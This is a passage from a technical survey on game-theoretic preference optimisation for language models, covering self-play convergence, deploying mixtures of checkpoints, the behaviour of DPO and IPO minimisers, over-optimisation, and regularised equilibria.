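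Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a method of the same name independently and abbreviate it to SPPO. They start from the multiplicative weights update and turn each step into a regression. The new policy should satisfy

log[p′(y)/p(y)] = η u(y) − log Z

for every response, and training minimises the squared error in this equation on responses sampled from p. As *RSPO* (2025) also notes, this squared error implements an exponentiated-gradient step, which is another name for multiplicative weights.

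The SPPO theorem gives a gap of order 1/√T for the average of the policies. It requires a step size of order 1/√T and a regression that the model can solve exactly. The second condition is hard to meet because a neural network has to represent the new probability of every response to every prompt. Chen and colleagues also list SPPO's guarantee as applying only to the average policy.

The practical version of SPPO also departs from the theorem by estimating each payoff from comparisons among a handful of sampled responses, and by dropping the log Z term, which is hard to estimate. (In the SPPO paper's notation, which uses win probabilities, a constant η/2 replaces it.) Without that term, the targets p(y) · exp(η u(y)) add up to Z, which exceeds 1 when the policy is away from equilibrium, so no policy can match them all.

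Even with this approximation, the practical loss moves the policy away from any equilibrium p* that uses every response. With exact payoffs and a tabular policy, the least-squares solution falls short of every target, and the average shortfall in log-probability, weighted by p*, equals the increase in KL(p* ‖ p).

In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) also divide training into a series of regressions. Each round collects a large batch of responses and fits the policy's log-probabilities to win rates against the current policy, using a classification loss instead of a squared error. Their theoretical results are that the algorithm converges to the equilibrium on average, that it can improve monotonically from one round to the next, and that the error of each round's regression is bounded. This bound limits the learned policy's distance from that round's target,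 not from the equilibrium.

Each policy can beat the one before it while the sequence circles the equilibrium, so monotonic improvement in this sense does not guarantee last-iterate convergence. Under exact multiplicative weights, the new policy p′ never loses to the old policy p on average, because the update moves probability towards responses that beat p. In the worked example, the new policy wins 50.5% of comparisons with the old one while moving further from the equilibrium. A developer who compared each checkpoint only with its predecessor would see a win every time, even as the policies kept circling.

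The practical version is further from the theory. Rosset and colleagues use GPT-4 to judge the responses, add GPT-4's own responses to the training data, and train only on pairs with a large difference in quality. Wu and colleagues point out that the practical version also uses the DPO loss instead of the loss used in the theory.

### When self-play settles down

The drift proof requires an equilibrium that uses every response. At the other extreme, suppose that one response w beats every other by a margin of at least Δ. The only equilibrium is then to always answer w, and KL(p* ‖ p) is −log p(w). Its change in one step is log Z − η u(w). The second term vanished in the drift proof, but here u(w) is at least Δ · (1 − p(w)) because w beats everything else. A short calculation shows that log Z is at most 2η²L² · (1 − p(w)) when η is no larger than 1/L. For any step size below Δ/(2L²), η u(w)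 therefore exceeds log Z and the KL divergence falls. The probability of w rises at every step, and its distance from one eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Plain multiplicative weights then has linear last-iterate convergence, even if the losing responses form a cycle among themselves.

Convergence can still be slow. Suppose three responses form a cycle with margins of 1/6, and people prefer a fourth to each of them with probability at least 0.51. The argument requires a step size below 0.18. At half that step size, once the fourth response dominates, the argument guarantees only that the remaining error shrinks tenfold about every 5,100 steps.

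Swamy and colleagues give a related result for the case where the winner's margin is at least as large as any margin among the losers. The losers' probabilities under the individual policies then fall exponentially, and the average policy's error falls roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of alternatives, so it is of little use for the enormous set of possible responses to a prompt.

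When preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and a single response has the highest score, that response beats all the others and self-play converges to it. Preference cycles can prevent convergence only when they involve the best responses.

Many games fall between these extremes, with an equilibrium that mixes several responses and excludes the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that, in continuous time, the probability of playing actions that no equilibrium uses shrinks toward zero, and play then generally keeps cycling among the others. A tabular policy learns each prompt separately, so in this idealised setting self-play would settle on the best answer for prompts that clearly have one. For prompts where the leading answers form a cycle, the response users see most often would depend on when training stopped.

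## Whether the average policy can be deployed

Papers on preference games usually reject deploying the average policy because of the storage and compute it requires, even though the average still converges when self-play circles the equilibrium. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls averaging prohibitive because it would require storing every past model and running a forward pass through each. Wang and colleagues also object to the storage and inference compute. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, add that averaging the outputs of several models requires serving all of them at once, which to their knowledge nobody has done.

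The policy analysed in theory is often not the one used in practice. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024), in which one model writes prompts and another answers them, proves its theorem for the average policies, but its practical algorithm returns the last ones. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a last-iterate theorem to justify deploying the final policy instead of a uniform mixture of the policies from every iteration.

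The objection is right about storage but wrong about forward passes, at least for generating responses.

### Serving a mixture

Suppose that self-play on the three-response cycle leaves three checkpoints, or saved copies of the model:

| | A | B | C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Second checkpoint | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Third checkpoint | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
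| Equal mixture | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

An opponent that always answers C wins 78% of comparisons with the first checkpoint, and each of the other two checkpoints has an opponent that beats it equally often. No opponent wins more than half of its comparisons with the mixture.

To serve the mixture, the developer picks one checkpoint at random for each prompt and generates the whole response with it. The probability of answering A is then (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, as in the table. The same method works for any number of checkpoints and any set of responses, and each response takes as much computation as one from a single model. Munos and colleagues contrast ordinary mixtures, which can be sampled this way, with geometric ones, which can't be sampled by choosing one policy and generating the whole response with it.

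A developer needs to run a forward pass through every checkpoint only to compute the probability that the mixture gives to a particular response. This probability is needed to use the mixture as the reference policy in further training, for instance, but not to answer users.

Another way to combine models is to average their probabilities for each successive token (a word or part of a word). This requires running all of them, which may be why people think the average policy does too. With fixed weights, this method also doesn't produce the average policy. If one checkpoint always writes "left left" and another always writes "right right", averaging at each token with equal weights produces "left right" a quarter of the time, although neither checkpoint ever writes it.

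### Storage and hosting

At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, and 100 checkpoints take up 1.6 TB. This is a modest amount of disk space, but checkpoints must be in accelerator memory to respond quickly. The weights of all 100 would fill twenty 80 GB accelerators, while a single model fits on one.

The extra memory matters less for larger services. A company running 300 copies of its model could load each checkpoint onto three of them and use no more memory than before, while a developer with a single copy would need all the extra memory. Conversations add a smaller overhead. Each turn is a new prompt, so the server should draw a new checkpoint. That checkpoint has to process the whole conversation again because it can't reuse another checkpoint's cached computations.

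Low-rank adapters greatly reduce the memory needed for hosting. The developer freezes the original model and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix, formed as the product of two thin matrices. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model, a set of rank-16 adapters for all the matrices in the transformer layers has about 42 million parameters and takes up 84 MB. One hundred sets take up 8.4 GB, or about 24 GB with the shared base model, which fits on one accelerator. However, training has to use adapters from the start, which limits how far the policy can change.

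Many experiments are small enough that a mixture could be tested without any of this. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for up to 42 iterations. Storing all 42 iterates would take about 126 GB, so I think they could have measured the mixture directly.

Longer runs may have thousands of steps, and the proofs average over all of them. Under exact multiplicative weights, the absolute changes in the response probabilities sum to at most ηL per step, where η is the step size and L the largest preference margin. Keeping only every k-th policy therefore adds at most (k − 1)ηL² to the gap. With the step size that gives the best average-iterate bound, keeping every third policy at most doubles that bound. This calculation is pessimistic: near the equilibrium of the three-response cycle, the average of a few checkpoints spaced evenly around a loop is almost exactly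 the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.1, four checkpoints taken 68 steps apart would be enough.

A mixture also leaves the developer with many models to audit, and it keeps early checkpoints in use even though they may be much worse than later ones. Dropping the early checkpoints can weaken the guarantee. The regret argument can start at any step s, but its bound then depends on log(1/p_s(y)), where y is the best opponent's response. If the policy gives some responses almost no probability by step s, p_s(y) may be tiny and the bound large.

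The guarantee for the average policy is unusually robust to imperfect training. Its gap is always twice the regret per step, so errors in the updates affect the gap only through the regret. The proof doesn't need every step to bring the current policy closer to an equilibrium.

### Averaging weights or logits

Averaging the checkpoints' weights would give the developer a single model, but not the average policy. Averaging logits, the scores that a model exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities, also gives a different policy. For example, if two policies assign probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) to two responses, the average policy gives the first response probability 0.7. The differences between the policies' logits are log 9 and 0, which average to log 3, so averaging logits gives that response probability 0.75. Averaging logits favours the more confident policy. If the first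 policy's probability for the first response rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average policy gives that response about 0.75, while averaging logits gives it 0.91.

Averaging logits works for the three checkpoints in the table only because they are symmetric. The policies (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) and (1/15, 7/15, 7/15) also have a uniform mixture, with a gap of zero, but averaging their logits gives about (0.247, 0.377, 0.377), with a gap of 0.104.

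Averaging weights introduces a further error, because a network's logits aren't linear in its weights. In a toy network whose logit difference is the product of two weights, (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both give a difference of 2, and so a probability of 0.88. Their average, (0, 0), gives a probability of 0.5, so averaging the weights of two identical policies produces a different policy. Checkpoints from one run are usually much closer together than this, which keeps the error small, but if their policies barely differ, there is also little for averaging to correct.

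Munos and colleagues use averaged weights in Nash-EMA, an algorithm based on fictitious play. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly plays the best response to the uniform mixture of the opponent's past strategies, and the mixture converges to an equilibrium. Nash-EMA replaces the mixture with a single model whose weights are an exponential moving average of past weights, and trains the current policy against it. This requires storing only one extra model, but the convergence proof for fictitious play no longer applies. Munos and colleagues acknowledge "no guarantee" that the averaged weights represent the mixture of past policies, though they cite earlier work suggesting that they may be a reasonable first-order approximation.

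They trained summarisation models for 10,000 steps and used PaLM 2, a much larger model, as the judge. They tested two averaging rates, with memories of roughly 1,000 and 2,000 steps. With the longer memory, the judge preferred the averaged-weight model to the final policy in 65.9% of comparisons. With the shorter memory, the figure was 48.0%, within sampling error of an even split.

The same comparisons roughly indicate how exploitable each model is. With the longer memory, the best of the other 13 models won 73.0% of comparisons against the final policy but only 55.3% against the averaged-weight model. This is encouraging for weight averaging, although a stronger opponent outside that group could do better. None of the 14 models was a true mixture of checkpoints, so the experiment can't measure how much is lost by averaging weights instead. The averaged model also didn't clearly improve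 on plain self-play, which won 51.2% of the comparisons between the two.

### Distilling the mixture

A more direct way to get a single model is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the mixture. The developer can save the responses self-play generates at every step, which takes far less space than saving the checkpoints. If the prompts come from the same distribution throughout, a uniform sample of these responses is a sample from the average policy. Fine-tuning the student on this sample reduces KL(p̄ ‖ q), where p̄ is the average policy and q is the student.

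Munos and colleagues cite a similar method, Heinrich and Silver's (2016) version of fictitious play for neural networks. One network learns to beat the opponents' average behaviour, and another learns to imitate the first network's past behaviour.

How much of the guarantee survives depends on how well the student imitates the mixture. Pinsker's inequality gives

gap(q) ≤ gap(p̄) + √(2 · KL(p̄ ‖ q))

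The divergence over a whole response must be at most 0.005 to add no more than 0.1 to the gap. Divergences add up over tokens, so a 500-token response allows only 0.00001 per token. At 0.001 per token, the bound adds 1, the largest gap possible. The inequality assumes that an opponent can exploit every error the student makes, so a real student may do much better. But someone would have to measure the student's exploitability, because the proof gives little assurance.

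### Computing an equilibrium for each prompt

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and solves a small game for each prompt. It draws N responses from the model, compares every pair using a learned preference model, and looks for an equilibrium among those N responses. One of its algorithms, Best-of-Nash, solves this game by linear programming. The other, Nash Mirror Descent, runs a variant of multiplicative weights and returns the average of its iterates. This average is easy to compute because each policy is a list of N probabilities.

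The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on any training run. It bounds the gap under people's true preferences by 3εC for Best-of-Nash and 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent, where ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of the original model's responses. C is the coverage, which equals one over the smallest probability the original model gives to any response. With three equally likely responses and an error of 0.01, C is 3, the theorems require 64 samples, and the two bounds are 0.09 and 0.15.

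For open-ended text, C is extremely large, so the bounds are useful only if we restrict the opponent to responses that the model is reasonably likely to write. A better inference-time method wouldn't solve this, because Hosseini and colleagues also prove that none can improve on εC by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The experiments used 64 responses per prompt on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, and another language model judged the results against reference answers. Nash Mirror Descent raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.1% on summarisation and from 23.9% to 46.7% on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. On summarisation, it roughly matched a version of the model trained with DPO. These gains are useful, but win rates against fixed reference answers don't measure how exploitable the policy is. The method also requires much more computation than serving a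 mixture of checkpoints, because each prompt needs 64 responses and 2,016 pairwise comparisons instead of one response and no comparisons.

### Playing the running average

In the reduction that *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* describes, each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm in the background but plays the running average of the policies it proposes. The difficulty is that the background algorithm needs to know the payoffs against the opponent's latest background policy, which nobody has played. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, the player can recover them:

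u_t = t · ū_t − (t − 1) · ū_{t−1}

where ū_t lists each response's payoff against the average policy at step t, and u_t lists the payoffs against the latest background policy.

In the three-response cycle, suppose the background policies are "always A" and then "always C". At the first step, the payoffs of A, B and C are (0, −0.4, 0.4). At the second, the players play the average policy, (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the payoffs are (−0.2, 0, 0.2). Doubling these and subtracting the first set gives (−0.4, 0.4, 0), the payoffs against "always C". The background algorithm therefore behaves as if its own policies had been played, and its average-iterate guarantee becomes a last-iterate guarantee with no loss. With optimistic multiplicative weights, a variant that counts the latest payoffs twice, the last-iterate gap is of order log(d)/T for games with d actions.

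The recovery step amplifies measurement errors. If each measured payoff can be off by 0.01, the recovered payoffs at step 100 can be off by almost 2, several times the largest possible margin. When players see only the payoffs of sampled actions, the algorithm must therefore hold each average policy fixed for a number of rounds that grows as t⁴, which slows its convergence to about T^(−1/5). This was still faster than earlier last-iterate methods under the same feedback. The paper attributes the advantage to the regret analysis, which is less affected by estimation errors than proofs that track progress at every step.

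Zhang improves the rate to about √(d/t) after t rounds when both players also see which actions were sampled, as they do when comparing two known responses. His algorithm gives less weight to background strategies that strongly favour actions the played strategy rarely samples, because payoff estimates for those actions are noisy. For a language model, though, d is the number of possible responses, so this rate is useful only for a short list of candidates.

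The reduction preserves the whole guarantee in a tabular game, but a language model still needs a way to represent the running average. The developer would have to serve a mixture throughout training, or distil a new student at every step and accept the distillation errors. It would be simpler to run ordinary self-play and form the mixture once at the end. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* notes that, for a fixed training length, an algorithm can trivially output the average at its last step. The reduction's advantage is that its guarantee holds at every step, which matters if people use the model while it is still learning. If they use it only after training, the reduction offers little over a mixture of checkpoints, and the final policy may still take 100 networks to represent.

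## Convergence of DPO and its online versions

Self-play circles the equilibrium because every update to the policy also changes its opponent. The original, offline form of DPO instead fits the policy to a fixed set of comparisons by lowering one loss function. With no opponent to change, the last policy is the obvious one to deploy, and there is no need for a mixture of checkpoints. However, the policy that minimises this loss may be easy to beat, and on typical preference data the loss has no finite minimiser.

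### The DPO loss

The derivation starts from the best policy for the penalised RLHF objective, which gives each response a probability proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log[p(y)/μ(y)] + β log Z

The normalising constant Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. The difference between two scores is then β · h(y, y′), where

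h(y, y′) = log[p(y)/μ(y)] − log[p(y′)/μ(y′)]

This log-ratio measures how far training has shifted the odds between two responses. Rafailov and colleagues insert the score difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and look for the policy that makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(β · h(y_w, y_l))

where y_w is the response the rater preferred, y_l is the one the rater rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Each gradient step weights a pair by σ(−βh), the probability that the policy's implied scores assign to the wrong choice. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly and confidently therefore have little influence.

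Since the dataset never changes, the loss is a fixed function of the policy. For a tabular policy, it is convex in the logits. If the gradient descent steps are small enough, each update lowers the loss until it reaches a minimum, so the policy cannot cycle. Random batches add noise, but the last-iterate results for stochastic gradient descent cover that case. A neural network makes the loss non-convex, so training may settle in a poor local minimum, but with small enough steps it still cannot cycle.

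### Finite and infinite minimisers

Suppose that many raters compare y with y′ and a share q of them prefer y. That pair's loss is lowest when σ(βh) = q, or

h = log[q/(1 − q)] / β

This is finite as long as the labels are mixed. If the data cover every pair of responses, with some labels in each direction, the whole loss has a single finite minimiser. The loss curves upwards around it in every direction that changes the policy, so the last iterate of gradient descent converges linearly.

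If raters always prefer y, no finite log-ratio h minimises the loss. With a step size of η, each step adds 2ηβ² · σ(−βh) to βh, and this increment shrinks towards zero as βh grows. After T steps, the loss is roughly 1/(2ηβ²T) and h is roughly log(2ηβ²T)/β, so the loss approaches zero while h grows without bound. Although h grows slowly, the odds between the two responses grow quickly. With β = 0.1, ten times as many steps multiply the odds by about ten billion.

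The policy's limit in this case is still to answer y every time. But this limit is the same for every β, so the penalty for leaving the reference policy no longer affects it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this problem and noted that small samples make it worse. If 80% of people prefer y, three independent raters will still all agree 52% of the time. Most preference datasets contain a given pair of responses only once, so for nearly every pair, the data favours only one response.

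One-sided labels don't always cause divergence. A finite minimiser exists exactly when a chain of wins leads from each response to every other. Otherwise, some group of responses never loses to the rest, and the loss keeps falling as that group's scores rise. A single rater's ranking always has such a group, since its top response never loses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a tabular policy for 18,000 steps on one ranking of three responses, and DPO converged to always giving the top response at every penalty strength they tried.

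They also explain why RLHF with a separate reward model may be less affected. The best-fitting scores are infinite there too, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the log-ratio a finite target. It replaces the DPO loss with

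[h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β)]²

For a pair with a one-sided label, the IPO loss has its minimum at h = 1/(2β). With two responses and a uniform reference policy, IPO gives the winner a probability of 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.993 for β = 0.1, while DPO gives it a probability of 1 in both cases. For mixed labels, the target for an isolated pair is (2q − 1)/(2β). The IPO loss is quadratic in the logits, so gradient descent on a tabular policy again converges linearly.

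IPO still needs coverage. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the minimiser of its loss is unique if the policy that generated the data gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy. If raters compare only two of three responses, the loss fixes the ratio of those two responses' probabilities but doesn't constrain the third's, so infinitely many policies minimise it. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that some of these minimisers can have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference policy. For a tabular policy, gradient descent leaves the third response's logit where it started, which is fairly harmless. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so training on two responses can move the third's logit anywhere.

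### Convergence to an exploitable policy

The three-response cycle shows that convergence has little to do with equilibrium. If the dataset compares each pair equally often, each response wins 90% of its comparisons with one rival and 10% with the other, or half overall. At the reference policy, every log-ratio is zero, so DPO predicts a win rate of one half for each response. This matches each response's overall win rate in the data, so the gradient is zero. Because the loss is convex and the data connect all three responses, the reference policy is the only minimiser.

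DPO training that starts at the reference policy therefore never changes it, whatever that policy is. If the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, DPO converges immediately to a policy with a duality gap of about 0.78. IPO has the same minimiser, since it also depends only on average win rates here.

In the usual DPO pipeline, developers sample pairs from the reference policy instead of equally, which can make the result worse. For example, the reference policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has a gap of 0.2. Most comparisons then involve A, and C does well because it beats A. With β = 0.1 and unlimited data, DPO converges to a policy that answers C about 97% of the time and has a gap of about 0.75.

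DPO can also converge to the wrong response when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses D, E, F, another 39% rank them E, F, D, and the remaining 1% rank them F, E, D. D beats each of the others 60% of the time, so always answering D is the only original equilibrium, and self-play with small enough steps would find it. But E beats F 99% of the time, which raises E's average win rate. If the data cover all pairs equally, the Bradley-Terry fit scores E about 0.29 higher than D. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO then answers E about 95% of the time, although most people prefer D, and the gap is about 0.19.

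### How sampling affects the rate

When preferences do fit the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of pairs affects how fast DPO converges. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse a tabular policy with exact gradients. They assume that all scores lie between 0 and 1 and that training starts at the reference policy. Their error is the largest difference between a true score difference and the one the policy implies, βh. They compare three ways of sampling pairs:

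| Sampling | Bound on the error after T steps | Steps to 0.01 | Steps to 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.588^T | 9 | 27 |
| Mixed, guided by the policy | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 4 | 5 |
| Mixed, guided by the true scores | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 3 | 5 |

Uniform sampling converges linearly, and Shi and colleagues construct an example with three responses in which it cannot converge faster. The mixed samplers converge quadratically, so each step roughly squares the error. Part of each update uses uniform pairs, and the rest uses pairs that match a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. The logistic function is flat for large score differences, so those pairs produce weak gradients, and sampling them more often compensates. With the right step size, this cancels the part of the error that would otherwise shrink only by a constant factor. The true scores are unknown, so the practical sampler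 uses the scores that the current policy implies.

The assumption that scores lie between 0 and 1 means that no response beats another in more than 73% of comparisons. With exact gradients, every pair then has mixed labels, which rules out the infinite minimisers that occur with real datasets. The error is measured on the scale of the scores, so the error in the log-ratio is 1/β times as large. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 changes the odds between two responses by about 10%.

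Gradient noise removes much of the advantage of a quadratic rate. Shi and colleagues prove that if the noise scale s is small enough, the mixed samplers reach a root-mean-square error of at most 14s in about log(1/s) steps. The policy-guided version uses a rejection step to achieve this. They prove no such guarantee for uniform sampling and leave its behaviour under noise as an open problem.

Nobody can sample uniformly from all possible responses to a prompt, so the language-model experiments drew responses from the current policy and from blends of it with the reference policy. A reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results. After three rounds on Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset, the new method beat the reference policy in 80.7% of test comparisons. DPO won 73.3% when trained on pairs from the reference policy and 78.3% when trained on pairs from the current policy. On a second dataset,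 the corresponding figures were 84.4%, 79.0% and 83.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from drawing responses from the current policy, which the theory treats as equivalent to uniform sampling, and the rest came from the new sampler.

### How online training moves the target

In iterative DPO, the developer samples pairs from the current policy, collects labels, trains on them, and repeats. Online DPO does the same with a new batch at every step. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy gives every response positive probability, changing the data does not change the minimiser, only which errors training corrects first. When preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, for example because they form a cycle, the fitted scores depend on which pairs the policy generates, so the minimiser changes from round to round.

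For IPO, the target moves even without cycles. If the pairs come from a policy q, the minimiser is

p(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(Pr(y ≻ q)/β)

This is the best reply to q with a KL penalty. Offline IPO computes this reply once, against whatever policy produced the dataset. Online IPO uses the current policy as q, so the policy stops changing only when it is the best penalised reply to itself. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that such a policy is the regularised equilibrium of the preference game. They also prove that the expected gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play, in which a policy improves its penalised payoff against a frozen copy of itself. Switching IPO from stored to fresh pairs is therefore enough to turn it into a self-play method.

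The stationary point of online DPO generally differs from the regularised equilibrium. With two responses, the two points match only if people are indifferent between the responses. For instance, if 80% of people prefer the first response, the equilibrium has a log-ratio of 0.3/β, while DPO's is log(4)/β, more than four times as large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ordinary RLHF solution remains a stationary point of online DPO.

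These results identify where online IPO can stop, but they don't establish that its last iterate converges there. Whether it does depends on how far the policy moves before the developer collects new data. For example, suppose that the three-response cycle has a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, and that the first round's pairs come from the policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). If the developer trains to convergence in every round, the policy gives C a probability of 67% after the first round, B 73% after the second, and A 72% after the third, so it cycles from round to round even though training converges within each one. A linear approximation near the equilibrium shows that this procedure converges only if β is above about 0.23, or above about 0.10 when the preference margins are 1/6.

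Small steps avoid this problem. In the same approximation, online IPO with one small enough gradient step per batch spirals inwards for any positive β. INPO, the algorithm from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, limits how far the policy moves in each round by penalising deviation from the current policy.

Fresh data also improve coverage, but only of responses that the policy already tends to write. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, point out that if the reference policy rarely produces an excellent response, online DPO may take a number of rounds exponential in 1/β to find it. An online run can therefore appear to have converged because it has stopped sampling new responses.

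Calandriello and colleagues tested online IPO on summarisation, using a policy with 770 million parameters. PaLM 2 preferred online IPO's summaries to those of online DPO in 60.8% of comparisons, and to those of a standard reinforcement-learning baseline in 79.1%. For every method except the baseline, the team saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps of a 30,000-step run, compared each with the baseline, and kept the best, so these figures don't describe the last iterate.

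### Quality can peak before training ends

Experimental evidence supports selecting checkpoints in this way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarisation models with up to 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method with a different loss. They varied the strength of the KL penalty and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. As the policies moved away from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied scores predicted the win rate well.

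This decline in quality while the training objective keeps improving is called over-optimisation. Infinite minimisers are one likely cause, since stopping early keeps the log-ratios finite. The results for IPO fit this explanation. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO and was less prone to over-optimisation, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. But the smallest IPO model deteriorated, so a finite target does not completely solve the problem.

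Rafailov and colleagues attribute much of the problem to poor coverage. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network on one comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, and the probabilities of both sequences in the comparison fell. The loss depends only on the ratio between those two probabilities, so it can improve while the policy increasingly produces sequences no rater has seen.

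Later work found the same pattern. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes two-pass summarisation runs in which existing methods peaked after 30–40% of the data, then deteriorated as their KL divergence from the reference policy grew. Its proposed remedy, reweighting the training examples, has an effect similar to early stopping.

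Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) warn in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that DPO can produce a model worse than the one it started from. They train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them so that a response is likely only if every policy gives it a reasonable probability. For a tabular policy, the amount of data this method needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with, while DPO needs good coverage of every policy it might learn. The method outperformed DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. However, the developer has to deploy the whole ensemble, whereas one of the main advantages of a good last iterate is that it can be deployed as a single model.

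Over-optimisation is consistent with the convergence theorems. Shi and colleagues assume exact preference probabilities for every response, and in that setting a smaller error guarantees that the penalised objective is closer to its best possible value. With a finite dataset, the last iterate can converge to the minimiser of the training loss while moving away from the policy people would prefer, in which case a faster algorithm passes the best checkpoint sooner.

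Developers therefore have to choose a checkpoint by generating responses and having people or a trusted model judge them. Barla and colleagues advise against choosing by the loss on held-out comparisons, because it is only loosely related to the quality of the model's responses. But when developers pick the checkpoint with the highest estimated win rate, that estimate tends to be too high. If 15 checkpoints were equally good and each win rate were estimated from 2,000 prompts, the highest estimate would be about two percentage points above the true value. Calandriello and colleagues dealt with this bias by retraining each method with its chosen settings and running the final comparisons on different prompts.

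## Regularised games and their equilibrium

Online IPO can stop only at the regularised equilibrium, the solution of a preference game in which both players are penalised for moving away from the reference policy. With small enough steps, the penalty makes self-play spiral into this equilibrium instead of circling it, so the final policy is guaranteed to converge. The penalty also moves the equilibrium away from that of the unregularised game, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

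### The penalised game

In the version that Munos and colleagues define, a player who picks policy p against policy q receives

Pr(p ≻ q) − β · KL(p ‖ μ) + β · KL(q ‖ μ)

Each player's payoff subtracts that player's own penalty and adds the opponent's. The two payoffs still add up to one and the game stays symmetric, so its value is still one half.

Against a fixed opponent, this is the penalised RLHF objective with win rates as the scores. At the equilibrium, which we write as p_β, the policy is the best reply to itself. Taking logarithms of the best-reply formula gives

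log p_β(y) = log μ(y) + u(y)/β + constant

where u(y) is the margin by which "always answer y" beats p_β, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that all the game-theoretic preference algorithms it discusses aim for this point.

Take the three-response cycle with margins of 0.4, a reference policy of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and β = 0.1:

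| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Payoff u against p_β | −0.038 | 0.004 | 0.034 |
| Multiplier exp(u/β) | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.41 |
| Probability × multiplier | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Equilibrium p_β | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Rescaling the fourth row gives the last row, which is also the policy that produces the payoffs in the second row. This policy's duality gap in the original game is about 0.07, compared with 0.2 for the reference policy and zero for the uniform policy.

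The original game can have many equilibria, but the penalised game has only one. Suppose that p and q both satisfy the equation above. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

log[p(y)/q(y)] = [P(p − q)](y)/β + constant

Multiplying both sides by p(y) − q(y) and summing over all responses turns the left-hand side into KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p). On the right, the constant drops out because p − q sums to zero, and the remaining term, (p − q)ᵀP(p − q)/β, is zero because P is skew-symmetric. Both divergences must therefore be zero, so p and q are the same policy. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness in much the same way, using a general theorem on concave games.

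This resolves the problem of ties. If people are indifferent between all the responses, the reference policy μ is the only regularised equilibrium. More generally, KL(p_β ‖ μ) is never larger than KL(q ‖ μ) for any original equilibrium q. The policy p_β can't beat q in the original game, so if it also had the larger penalty, it would lose to q in the penalised game and could not be an equilibrium there. For a tabular policy, as β shrinks to zero, p_β approaches the original equilibrium q with the smallest KL(q ‖ μ).

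### Why the policy spirals inwards

Self-play on the penalised game is multiplicative weights with the payoff u(y) − β log[p(y)/μ(y)]. The update becomes

log p′(y) = (1 − ηβ) log p(y) + ηβ log μ(y) + η u(y) + constant

so each step replaces a fraction ηβ of the current log-probabilities with those of the reference policy, then adds the payoffs.

Without a penalty, the divergence from an equilibrium that uses every response can't fall at any step. Repeating that calculation with the penalised payoffs, for small steps, shows that KL(p_β ‖ p) changes by about

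−ηβ · [KL(p ‖ p_β) + KL(p_β ‖ p)] + (η²/2) · variance of the penalised payoffs

The first term is new and always points inwards. The second is the outward drift from before. The first is proportional to η and the second to η², so the inward pull is larger than the drift if the steps are small enough.

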